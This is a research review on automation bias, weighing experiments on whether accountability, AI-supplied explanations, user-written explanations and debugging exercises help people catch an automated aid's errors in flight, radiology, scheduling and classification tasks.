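An operator can think of a good test for an aid's advice and still accept the advice without running the test. Writing an explanation doesn't require her to look at the instruments, but knowing that she will have to answer for her decision might make her do so.

### How an aid changes what people check

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had flight crews carry out a simulated engine shutdown using either a traditional paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the automated checklist's advice was to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, but 75% of pilots followed it. With the paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the advice can't account for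 all of the errors.

The crews also performed some of the steps from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that this discourages crews from gathering information, as does relying on the checklist to show the state of the aircraft. Recalling a procedure is active, like producing a word instead of reading it, but it seems to have given pilots no reason to look at the engine readings. A prompt to explain the aid's advice could fail in the same way if users can answer it from memory.

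In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red.

Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave correct instructions for 88 of the 100 events, gave wrong instructions for six and missed the other six.

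| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Correct responses, out of the 88 the aid got right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Any button press counted as noticing an event, even if it was the wrong button, so the first row measures attention more than skill. Students without the aid noticed 97% of these events and students with it 59%. (The report's discussion gives 65% for the second group, which doesn't fit its own count of 2.44 misses out of six.)

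The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still improved performance overall because it was right so often. But the students averaged 88.67 events right, compared with the 88 they would have got by doing exactly what the aid said. They also had instruments that were never wrong, which they could have used to catch all 12 of the aid's failures.

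After the flights, students rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings had followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Feeling less responsible may have made them careless, or they may just have been describing how they had worked. Either way, the result is a reason to try giving operators that responsibility back.

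In a second experiment, 144 students did the same kind of task, alone or in pairs. Skitka found no significant reduction in commission errors, in which students followed a wrong instruction, from adding a second person, from training that said students *must* verify every instruction, or from displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that also described the errors people make with automation, and how to avoid them, did reduce these errors. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training made no difference to omission errors, in which students missed an event that the aid failed to announce.

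### Expecting to answer for a decision

The students told to verify had an obligation to do so, but nobody was going to ask them about it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes this kind of responsibility from accountability, which means being ready to explain one's conduct to someone else.

Accountability has reduced several errors of judgement in studies that did not involve automation. Wilkins reviews studies by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify themselves gave less weight to the first information they received, and some thought about an issue in a more complex way. An aid's advice is often the first thing a user sees, so accountability could make users rely on it less.

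In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Making the students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both omission and commission errors. What operators are accountable for probably matters, because expecting questions about their speed rather than their accuracy would give them a reason to skip checking the gauges.

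Jovchevski and colleagues also report that students in the experiment who believed computers make better decisions than people were only slightly more likely to follow wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick thought such beliefs matter less, and attention and effort matter more, when information contradicting the aid is harder to get. If they are right, persuading operators that an aid is fallible won't be enough when checking it takes work.

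*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly, and made fewer errors. But these comparisons group people by how accountable they felt, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whether or not anyone tells them they are accountable.

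*Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance, although the pilots who felt accountable did better. Professional pilots may already expect to answer for what they do, which would leave an experimenter little to add. Students in a laboratory have much less at stake, so experiments on them may exaggerate how much accountability would help at work.

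Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in this experiment were more prone to omission errors, whereas experience helped the radiologists in the mammography experiment resist wrong advice. Making operators answerable may therefore be worthwhile even when they are experienced, provided it changes what they look at.

Later tests are few and their results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. This result alone doesn't show that accountability reduced errors. The difference could have disappeared because accountable students checked the less reliable aid more carefully, or because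 those with the more reliable aid did worse.

Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation game with an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest were told that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports that people who expected the interview shared more resources with the agent but did not rate themselves significantly more prepared to justify their decisions. The instructions changed behaviour without clearly changing how accountable people felt, the reverse of the problem with the pilots. People who expected the interview may also have shared more simply because they thought someone was watching. Sharing resources with an agent is also a different outcome from catching its mistakes.

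The evidence from a current type of AI aid is discouraging. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring with an AI tool. It helped to show people ratings of each candidate on several factors instead of one overall score, but not to emphasise that they were responsible for the final decision. In Wilkins's terms, this emphasis gave them an obligation, but it's doubtful that they expected anyone to question them about it. An on-screen reminder of responsibility is easy to add, but it looks more like displaying the word "Verify" than like a meeting with a supervisor.

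### Justifying a decision and explaining the advice

Justifying a decision means defending one's own conduct, while explaining the aid's advice means working out why the aid gave it. Suppose the radiologist in the fibroadenoma case knows that a colleague will ask about some of her decisions next week. She might prepare by looking at the calcifications again. Or she might decide that "The aid flagged it, and I didn't want to take a risk" will be a good enough answer.

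That excuse would not be an adequate answer if she were asked to explain why the aid chose category 4. But if nobody will ever read her explanation, she faces no consequences for a careless one.

Accountability gives people a reason to check an aid's advice but doesn't direct their attention to anything specific. Self-explanation gives them something specific to think about, but little reason to do it well. Either could lead someone to find evidence that contradicts the aid, or to come up with an excuse for ignoring it.

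Accountability was unusually likely to help in the flight experiments because a gauge that never failed showed the correct answer. A student who looked at it needed no special knowledge to see that the aid was wrong. A radiologist has no such gauge. If she is inexperienced, she may examine the mass much more carefully because of next week's meeting and still not know what coarse calcifications mean. She may then follow the aid because that seems easier to defend than her own uncertain opinion.

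The success of accountability in the flight task shows that people can catch more of an aid's errors when they have a reason to look and can understand what they see. Writing an explanation might give them such a reason, but the experiment did not test that, so it doesn't show that self-explanation would work. It also doesn't show whether accountable students learned anything about when the aid fails.

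The two steps are also easy to confuse in practice. If users suspect that a supervisor will read their explanations, an apparent benefit of explaining could come from accountability. To separate the two, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of explaining or not explaining and expecting or not expecting to be questioned. Users who explain without expecting questions would have to believe that their explanations were private.

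According to Wilkins, a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. Researchers could also test whether users check more because they expect to be asked for an explanation or because they give one. They could ask for explanations on a random fifth of cases, with no warning until the advice appears. If users checked more on all cases, the expectation would be the likely reason. If they checked more only on the cases with a prompt, the likely reason would be the explaining itself.

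Lerner and Tetlock's second condition is hard to meet at work, because staff usually know what their managers think. A radiologist whose department has just bought an expensive aid may assume that agreeing with the aid is the safe choice. Being answerable to that department could then make her more likely to accept wrong advice.

### When only overrides need a reason

Many organisations would find it natural to ask for a reason only when someone rejects the aid's advice, since this saves time when people agree with it. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?* warns that staff may fear needing extensive evidence to justify an override. In its example of a bank, staff feel safe following the model because it has been validated and managers track whether they follow it. The article is commentary, and experiments isolating the effect of such a rule are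 hard to find, but simple arithmetic shows why the concern is reasonable.

As before, let A be the cost of accepting wrong advice and B the cost of rejecting correct advice. Let p be the user's estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong, and J the personal cost of justifying a rejection, in time and worry. A user who weighs all these costs will reject the advice only if

pA > (1 − p)B + J

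which is the same as

p > (B + J) / (A + B)

If A and B are both 1 and no justification is needed, a radiologist rejects advice that she thinks is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If J is 0.4, the threshold rises to 70%. If she is 60% sure that category 4 is wrong, she then accepts it even though she has noticed the problem. If J is 1 or more, she never rejects the advice, however sure she is that it is wrong.

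Requiring a reason for every decision would remove the difference if both reasons took the same effort, because J would then appear on both sides and cancel out. But in practice, "I agree with the aid" is quick to write and unlikely to attract questions. If the effort is 0.1 for accepting and 0.4 for rejecting, the threshold is still 65%.

Such a rule could still improve overall accuracy. Take the invented user from the signal detection example, who rejects 30% of wrong advice and 5% of correct advice. Suppose that having to justify overrides makes this user more reluctant to reject any advice, so the rates fall to 20% and 2.5% while sensitivity stays the same. With an aid that is 98% reliable, accuracy would rise from 93.7% to about 96%, because the user would reject correct advice half as often. Managers would see fewer overrides and better results, but 80% of the aid's errors would get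 through, up from 70%.

The rule might also help by making people check before they override. A radiologist who has to write down why category 4 is wrong may look again and find that the margin is less smooth than she thought. That would reduce mistaken rejections without making her accept more wrong advice. But she would have no such reason to look again at advice she was about to accept, which is where commission errors occur. If an organisation can ask for only some explanations, it could choose the cases at random before the user decides, so that disagreeing with the aid doesn't create extra work.

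## Explanations supplied by the aid

An organisation could have the aid supply explanations instead of asking users to explain the advice themselves. Reading an explanation usually takes less time than writing one, so self-explanation is worth the extra time only if it helps more than a supplied explanation does, not just more than no explanation.

### More acceptance, but not more errors caught

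In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer a simulated ship to avoid hitting another. An aid advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The students had learned that they should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students beforehand that the aid considered this rule as well as safety and efficiency. The students followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rule. They followed 68% of the wrong advice, compared with 85% in the earlier study.

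This looks promising, but the experiment had no control group, and the researchers had changed the aid as well as the instructions. Each student saw only four wrong recommendations. The students followed 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. It is also unclear whether the students steered more safely than people in the earlier study, because Pharmer and colleagues first conclude that they did and later that they didn't.

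In the second experiment, 56 students received similar instructions, and half of them also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. Its stated confidence was 75–80% on the easiest problems, where it was never wrong, and 65–69% on the hardest, where it was wrong 41% of the time. Seeing these figures had no significant effect on how much correct or wrong advice students followed, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid. One possible reason is that the figures understated the difference in accuracy, since stated confidence fell by only about ten points between the easiest and hardest problems while accuracy fell by 41.

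The aid in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* gave reasons for its advice, which a confidence figure does not. It advised students which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, and was right 80% of the time. With low detail, students saw how much weight it gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. With high detail, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each of these, and a chart of the conditions included in its calculation, such as rain. If the aid had left the rain out, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

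In the first of two experiments, 73 students accepted 92% of the correct advice with high detail and 88% with low detail, but they rejected no more of the wrong advice with high detail. A second experiment with 88 students had the same pattern. The researchers then pooled these results with four earlier studies that used much the same task. On average, more detail made decisions faster and improved sensitivity. Sensitivity improved because students accepted more of the correct advice; they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the display showed them where the aid had gone wrong.

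The third experiment, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a language model as the aid. The 240 participants judged from photographs and technical details whether a used car's price was reasonable or too high, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only this advice. Others also saw a written explanation, the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, or both the explanation and the verdicts.

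| What the aid added | Correct advice accepted, without → with | Wrong advice rejected, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Ships: confidence figure | 74.5% → 76.2% | 48.7% → 39.4% |
| Vehicles: high instead of low detail (first experiment) | 88% → 92% | no reliable difference |
| Cars: written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Cars: separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

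Neither change in the ship experiment was statistically reliable. In the car experiment, both additions reliably increased acceptance of correct advice, but only the separate verdicts reliably reduced rejection of wrong advice.

With written explanations, people's decisions were correct about 2.9 percentage points more often. They accepted correct advice 4.7 points more often, which added about 3.5 points to overall accuracy because three quarters of the advice was correct. They also missed slightly more of the errors, which took away about 0.6 points. The gain was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned, but would have been borderline in a two-sided test.

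There was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Their ability to do so, measured by d' from the pooled rates, was very low both without explanations (0.27) and with them (0.35). Even the people who saw explanations and separate verdicts got 66.9% right, when they could have got 75% right by copying the aid.

Seeing the separate verdicts mainly affected people's decisions when the verdicts agreed. People who could see this agreement accepted 80.0% of the correct advice, compared with 70.8% for people who couldn't, and rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. But agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the aid was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. Seeing the verdicts disagree made no difference to what people did.

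Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. A user who explains the aid's advice might be similarly misled if her explanation feels like a second opinion.

### Letting users ask for more detail

In both vehicle experiments, students could also choose between low and high detail for a third of the missions. The researchers hoped that students who chose high detail would study it more carefully.

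Students chose high detail on only 39% of these missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. Students were no more accurate when they could choose the level of detail than when the researchers chose it for them.

In the first experiment, students mostly asked for detail on missions they had rated as difficult. That is sensible, but it does not help with errors on cases that look easy. An optional box where users explain the advice would probably have the same weakness. The radiologist might fill it in when a mammogram puzzled her and skip it when a wrong recommendation looked obviously right.

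### Reading the reason instead of looking at the evidence

A supplied explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 nurses and ward managers to review an AI system's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person accepted or declined twelve suggestions, six of which came with short explanations such as "reduction of overstaffing". Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

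With explanations, the median share of viewing time that people spent on the suggestions and their explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Some change in these shares is inevitable when there is more text to read, but people did not look at the screen for longer overall. They averaged about 162 seconds with and without explanations, and their average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, though the drop in seconds was not statistically reliable.

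People accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way, and were about equally confident in their decisions. Most of their comments on the explanations were positive. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people and took the place of checking. An experienced ward manager may also need less time with the plan once she knows what a suggestion is for. The researchers didn't measure how many suggestions people were right to accept, so we can't tell whether looking less at the plan made them miss anything.

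There is other evidence that seeing an aid's reasoning can do harm. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction could be less likely to notice its large errors.

Writing an explanation could distract users in the same way, since someone who is typing isn't looking at the scan. Researchers could use eye tracking to check whether people look back at the scan while they write.

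The nurse-scheduling study also shows one advantage of having users explain things themselves. The system forecast how much care patients would need and drew a band around each forecast, which was wider when the forecast was more uncertain. When the researchers asked which day's forecast was the most uncertain, some people picked the day on which the band was highest instead of widest, even with a note on how to read it. The researchers could hear where people went wrong because they were thinking aloud, whereas a user who only reads an explanation can misunderstand it without anyone noticing.

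### Learning from a wrong explanation

An aid can give correct advice but explain it incorrectly. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what people learn from such explanations by having 160 people sort photographs of buildings by architectural style (Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian). Most people know little about these styles, so the participants had something to learn.

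Everyone first classified six buildings alone, then twelve with or without help, then another six alone. For the middle twelve, one group had no help, one received the AI's classification, one received the classification with a correct explanation, and one received it with an incorrect explanation. The AI's classifications were always right. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the photograph but described them as typical of the wrong style.

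People who had received incorrect explanations did worse when they later classified buildings alone, and they described the styles less accurately. This happened even though everyone could click a button during the middle part to read a correct description of each style.

Incorrect explanations also led to worse decisions while people still had the AI's help. The advice was always right, so people can only have lost accuracy by rejecting it. This is understandable, since an explanation that doesn't fit the advice is normally a reason to doubt it. But it means a bad explanation can cause underreliance as well as teach people something false.

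The experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch errors, because all the advice was correct. It does show that users can learn the wrong reason for a correct recommendation. The same could happen with reasons users come up with themselves. If the aid correctly rates a mass as suspicious because of its jagged margin, but the radiologist writes that the rating must be due to the calcifications, a biopsy that finds cancer will seem to confirm her explanation.

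Supplied explanations have an advantage here if designers can check them in advance, which they can't do with explanations that users write. But a language model that writes a new explanation for every case can also make mistakes that nobody has checked for.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

Supplied explanations sometimes help people catch errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that people skip checking when it takes more effort than the risk of a mistake justifies. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

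The researchers tested this with mazes. People had to say which of four exits a path led to, with help from a simulated AI that suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In one version, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following it.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small or medium-sized mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium-sized ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns. In a maze that large, following the highlighted path to check it takes less work than exploring the many dead ends to find a solution.

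Further experiments supported other parts of the account. Explanations that were easier to use reduced overreliance more. A highlighted line through a maze is much easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right, up", even though both give the same path. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more money for correct answers.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. Anyone can see that a path that crosses a wall is definitely wrong, and the researchers ensured that every wrong suggestion came with such a path. A heatmap over a mammogram shows the area the aid flagged as suspicious, but a radiologist still has to decide whether the calcifications there are harmless, which is much the same work as she would do without the aid.

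This could also explain the car and vehicle results. The car explanations gave reasons for a price verdict but no easy way to test it. In the vehicle task, students could check the chart only by finding the relevant conditions on the map, which was a large part of the task.

But when an explanation doesn't help, it is easy to say afterwards that checking it must have been too hard. A proper test would measure how long people need to check an explanation and to do the task alone, then use those times to predict which explanations will help. One of the vehicle experiments also fits the account poorly. Students stood to lose more of their bonus for mistakes on missions marked as high risk, but they did not ask for more detail on these missions or reject more of the wrong advice. In an earlier experiment with a similar task and bonus, participants checked more and were better at rejecting wrong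 advice when the risk was higher, so the evidence on incentives is mixed.

### What a prompt to explain adds to the cost

The account can be written as a simple inequality, which also covers self-explanation. Let q be the user's estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong, and L the effort the user would be willing to spend to avoid accepting wrong advice. Accepting the advice then has an expected cost of qL. Let V be the effort of checking. If checking always reveals an error, and is easier than doing the task alone, the user checks when

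V < qL

Now suppose that the user must write an explanation, which takes an effort E. If she has to write it whether or not she checks, E appears on both sides:

V + E < qL + E

E cancels out, so the prompt costs effort but gives the user no new reason to check. It changes the decision only if writing the explanation does part of the checking. If S is the effort of that part, only V − S remains, and the user checks when

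V − S < qL

Suppose the operator with the hot bearing thinks the aid is wrong 20% of the time and would spend 60 seconds to avoid a mistake. Checking the advice is then worth at most 12 seconds of her time (20% of 60). If she needs 20 seconds to find the temperature of the neighbouring pump's bearing and compare it with hers, she won't check.

Asking "Why is the advice right?" doesn't change this, because she can answer without looking at anything new, and checking still takes 20 seconds. If the prompt asks her to include the neighbouring bearing's temperature, she has to find it anyway. If that takes 15 of the 20 seconds, making the comparison takes only 5 more, so it is now worth doing.

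A prompt could even make checking less likely. If writing a reason for the advice lowers her estimate of the chance of an error from 20% to 10%, she will spend 6 seconds on checking instead of 12. Under time pressure, writing also leaves her less time to check.

It is harder to make pointing to evidence worthwhile when the aid is very reliable. If the aid is wrong 2% of the time, accepting its advice loses the operator only 1.2 seconds on average. On this account, she would type in the neighbouring temperature because she has to, but would not spend another 5 seconds thinking about what it means.

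If designers know which reading would reveal an error, they may not need to ask the user to explain the aid's advice. The aid could display "This bearing is 12 degrees hotter than the one next to it", which would take the user a few seconds to read. Asking for an explanation would then be worthwhile only if it had a benefit that this message lacks.

Users who explain the advice themselves may find evidence the aid has overlooked. The aid's own explanation will usually favour its advice. If the aid has never learned that coarse calcifications are a sign of a harmless mass, its explanation won't include the fact that their shape contradicts category 4. A radiologist who tries to connect the image to the advice might notice this, if she knows what the shape means. The generation effect may also help her remember the aid's weakness.

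To test whether writing the explanation matters, researchers could give each user's explanation to a second user, who reads it while looking at the same case and advice for the same length of time. Both users would have the same reasons, but only the first would have had to produce them. If the writers rejected more wrong advice than the readers without rejecting more correct advice, this would suggest that writing an explanation helps users catch errors more than reading the same explanation does.

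## Asking users to review and explain an aid's decisions

Comparing people who write an explanation with people who read it is worthwhile only if explaining an aid's advice helps at all. A direct test would compare users who explain the advice with users who don't. A search for such a test under "self-explanation", "teach-back", "user-written explanation" and "written justification" found none, but one may exist under another name, such as "elaborative interrogation", learning researchers' term for asking people why a stated fact is true.

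*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on making AI explainable, already draws on psychological research on self-explanation and the illusion of explanatory depth. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) describes a "self-explanation scorecard", which ranks AI systems by how much they give users to help them explain the system to themselves. Systems at the bottom offer no explanation, while those higher up show users such things as how the AI reasons or examples of its mistakes. A radiologist who sees only "category 4", for example, has little information to use when she tries to explain the aid. But the scorecard only classifies systems, so a high rank doesn't show that users catch more errors.

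Some designers have made explaining compulsory. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes an interface for people learning to program. After the AI writes code, the learner has to answer three to five questions about parts of it before using it. A language model scores each answer out of five, and the interface shows the correct answer after the third attempt. The interface is designed to teach programming rather than to catch the AI's errors, and it relies on the language model to interpret the code correctly. If the model missed a bug, a learner could get full marks for explaining what the code was supposed to do.

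### Writing a rule for when to rely on the aid

The closest work to a direct test is *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), which presents a training method. For each question about a Wikipedia passage, users either answered it themselves or pressed a button to let an AI answer. They couldn't see the AI's answer before choosing, so to use the button well they had to know which kinds of question the AI was good at. The AI was simulated, with a fixed error rate for each group of topics, such as musicians or films.

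For each training example, the user went through four steps:

1. Answer the question, with the option of letting the AI do it.
2. See the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether it would have been better to rely on the AI.
3. See two contrasting examples and a description of similar questions.
4. Write a rule that describes this kind of question and says whether to rely on the AI for it.

In the fourth step, users describe when the aid fails, which is close to self-explanation. But by then they have already learned from the training whether the aid was right and what they should have done. Even if the whole method works, users might learn just as much from the first three steps alone.

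A rule can also be too broad or too narrow. Mozannar and colleagues examined this with simulated learners that remembered the training examples and applied each lesson to similar cases. Without training, the learners were about 17 percentage points less accurate than they would have been with the best possible use of the AI. After 30 examples, the gap was about 6 points, or about 10 if the learners misjudged how widely each lesson applied. Writing a rule down might help people judge how widely it applies, but it could also commit them to a bad rule, such as "ignore the aid whenever there are calcifications".

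The researchers had first looked for weaknesses in a real system, one of the best at this task, and found only a few small areas where it tended to fail. They built the simulated AI partly because its weaknesses would be easier to interpret. Users of a good real aid may find few patterns of failure to write rules about.

### An after-action review for a game-playing AI

The US Army developed the after-action review to help soldiers learn from training. A facilitator takes the team through what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted this review for people assessing an AI and compared it with a less structured way of looking for faults.

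Their 65 participants had experience with real-time strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They watched two AI players compete in a version of StarCraft II, in which each side buys buildings that produce troops and tries to destroy the other side's bases. The researchers told them that one player, the "Friendly AI", would lose, and asked them to find problems in its decisions.

The game paused at two of the Friendly AI's decisions so that participants could study a display of its reasoning. The display showed some of the moves the AI had evaluated, what it predicted would happen after each, and its estimated chance of winning. It contained ten known errors, five at each pause. In one, a damaged base regained health, which the rules of the game don't allow. In another, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two units of a kind when the opponent could have produced only one.

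The AI had made all ten of these errors itself, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot tests rarely noticed the subtle ones.

A coin toss assigned 33 people to the review and 32 to the control group. Both groups saw the same game and display but got different questions.

| Question | Review group | Control group | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the AI do next? | Yes | Yes | Prediction |
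| What did the AI just do? | Yes | Yes | Evidence |
| Why did it do that? | Yes | No | Self-explanation |
| What would you change about its decision? | Yes | No | The user's own judgement |
| Where in the display is there a problem? | Yes | Yes | Evidence |
| For each problem: what is it, why did it happen, and what would you change? | Yes | Only a description | Evidence, self-explanation and judgement |

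The review group could also give each problem their own label. They had to finish a row of the display before moving to another, while the control group could move around freely.

| Average per person | Review group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Score for finding the ten errors | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Score for accuracy of the reports | 17.9% | 11.6% |

For each error, people earned half the credit for marking the right place and up to the other half for describing the error correctly. The review group scored the equivalent of finding 2.3 of the ten errors, and the control group 0.8. All three differences in the table were statistically significant, though the last was only just so (p = 0.046).

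Khanna and colleagues write that people in the review group were almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an average odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the probabilities. The review group found about three times as much, based on the scores in the table.

People's reports were somewhat more accurate with the review, which suggests that they also got better at telling errors from correct predictions. If the review had only made them readier to report problems, they would probably have found more errors but been right less often. Even so, their reports earned less than a fifth of the possible credit. They lost some of it by reporting the same error twice or reporting something that wasn't on the researchers' list. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to report anything that might be a problem. Someone who rejected an aid's advice as freely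 as these people reported problems could easily do more harm than good.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from explaining. Both groups predicted the AI's next move and described what it had done, so those questions can't account for the difference. But asking "why" was one of several things that only the review group did.

One participant noticed that the AI predicted three more surviving marines than it had earlier, although nothing had changed to account for the difference. Asked why, the participant wrote, "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction." The participant had found the inconsistency by comparing numbers and could barely explain it. The rule about finishing each row may have helped others in the same way, by making them search more thoroughly.

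The labels may have helped too. People who used more labels that referred to arithmetic, the game or the AI's reasoning (such as "battlefield counting issues") tended to find more errors, with correlations of about 0.5. Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling may have prompted a kind of self-explanation. But people who understood the display better would probably have written better labels and found more errors anyway.

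The review group also spent significantly longer on both decisions, and the extra time alone could have produced some of the benefit. They did not report significantly more time pressure or mental effort, so the extra work may have been tolerable.

### Debugging an aid before relying on it

Khanna's participants found errors while answering the questions. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether examining an aid's mistakes helps people use its advice afterwards.

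In one experiment, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They first judged each review on their own, then saw an AI's advice, with the ten words that had most influenced it highlighted, and gave a final answer. Everyone judged ten reviews, went through eight more in one of several ways, and finished with another ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten. The researchers didn't tell people how accurate it was.

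For the eight reviews in the middle, three groups debugged the AI. The highlights showed how strongly each word suggested a genuine or a fake review. People corrected any highlights they thought were wrong and said whether the AI's advice was right. They then learned whether the advice was right and which highlights they should have changed. Typical feedback was that the AI had treated "hotel" as a sign of a fake review, although the word is usually neutral. The control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

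Half the advice in the debugging phase was wrong. One group saw the cases in random order, another saw the AI's good advice first, and another saw its bad advice first.

| Measure | All debugging groups: before → after | Bad advice first: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% → 28% | 39% → 29% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
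| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |

Anyone who had followed the AI every time would have got 80% right. People relied on it less after debugging, but only when its advice was right. Before debugging, when they disagreed with the AI, they kept their first answer 64% of the time if the AI was wrong and 62% of the time if it was right. Afterwards, the figures were 61% and 70%. They showed almost no sign of telling good advice from bad before debugging, and none after it. The figures for wrong advice rest on few cases, though, because each set of ten reviews contained only two wrong recommendations.

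He and colleagues think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early on led people to underestimate it. Reliance fell most in the group that saw the bad advice first, which fits this explanation. The researchers also suggest that debugging may have made the highlights seem less plausible, and that people who overrated their own ability may have been especially quick to dismiss the AI.

There are several reasons to doubt that early exposure caused the drop. In the longer version of the paper, He and colleagues compared the changes in reliance across all four groups, including the control group, and found no significant difference. Some of the drop may therefore have had a cause other than debugging, such as fatigue, since the session took 51 minutes on average. Across the three debugging groups, the fall in accuracy was statistically significant but the falls in reliance were not.

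People's estimates of the AI's accuracy hardly changed either. Before debugging, when no one had yet pointed out any of the AI's errors to them, all three groups thought it had been right on about six of the first ten reviews. The true number was eight. Debugging did not correct this underestimate. Afterwards, the group that saw the bad advice first estimated 5.6 and the other two about 6.

This result is not surprising. The AI was right in only half of the eight debugging cases, a rate the researchers chose deliberately to make people more critical without revealing its real accuracy. If people had treated those cases as typical, they would have underestimated the AI even more.

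Bharos's master's thesis (2022), in which he developed the debugging exercise, cites an earlier study in which people trusted an AI less when its reasoning differed from their own, even though its predictions were correct. Asking users to explain an aid's advice could also reduce their trust in this way. A radiologist might agree that a mass belongs in category 2 but decide that the aid must have chosen it for a bad reason, and then be less willing to follow its next correct recommendation.

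Bharos hoped that debugging would teach people to think critically about the AI, because finding its faults would require understanding it. But people could correct one highlight at a time without having to explain what the wrong highlights had in common or where else the AI might make the same mistake. The correct highlights also came from the researchers' guidelines on fake reviews, so the feedback taught people how to read a review more than how to predict the AI's errors. The experiment is evidence against this form of debugging, but it isn't evidence against self-explanation in general.

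### Finding faults and accepting advice

The review and the debugging exercise had different purposes. Khanna's participants were inspecting an AI they knew had faults. Participants in He's study were judging hotel reviews with an AI's help. Looking for faults suits an inspector, but it can worsen the decisions of someone who already has too little trust in an aid that is right 80% of the time.

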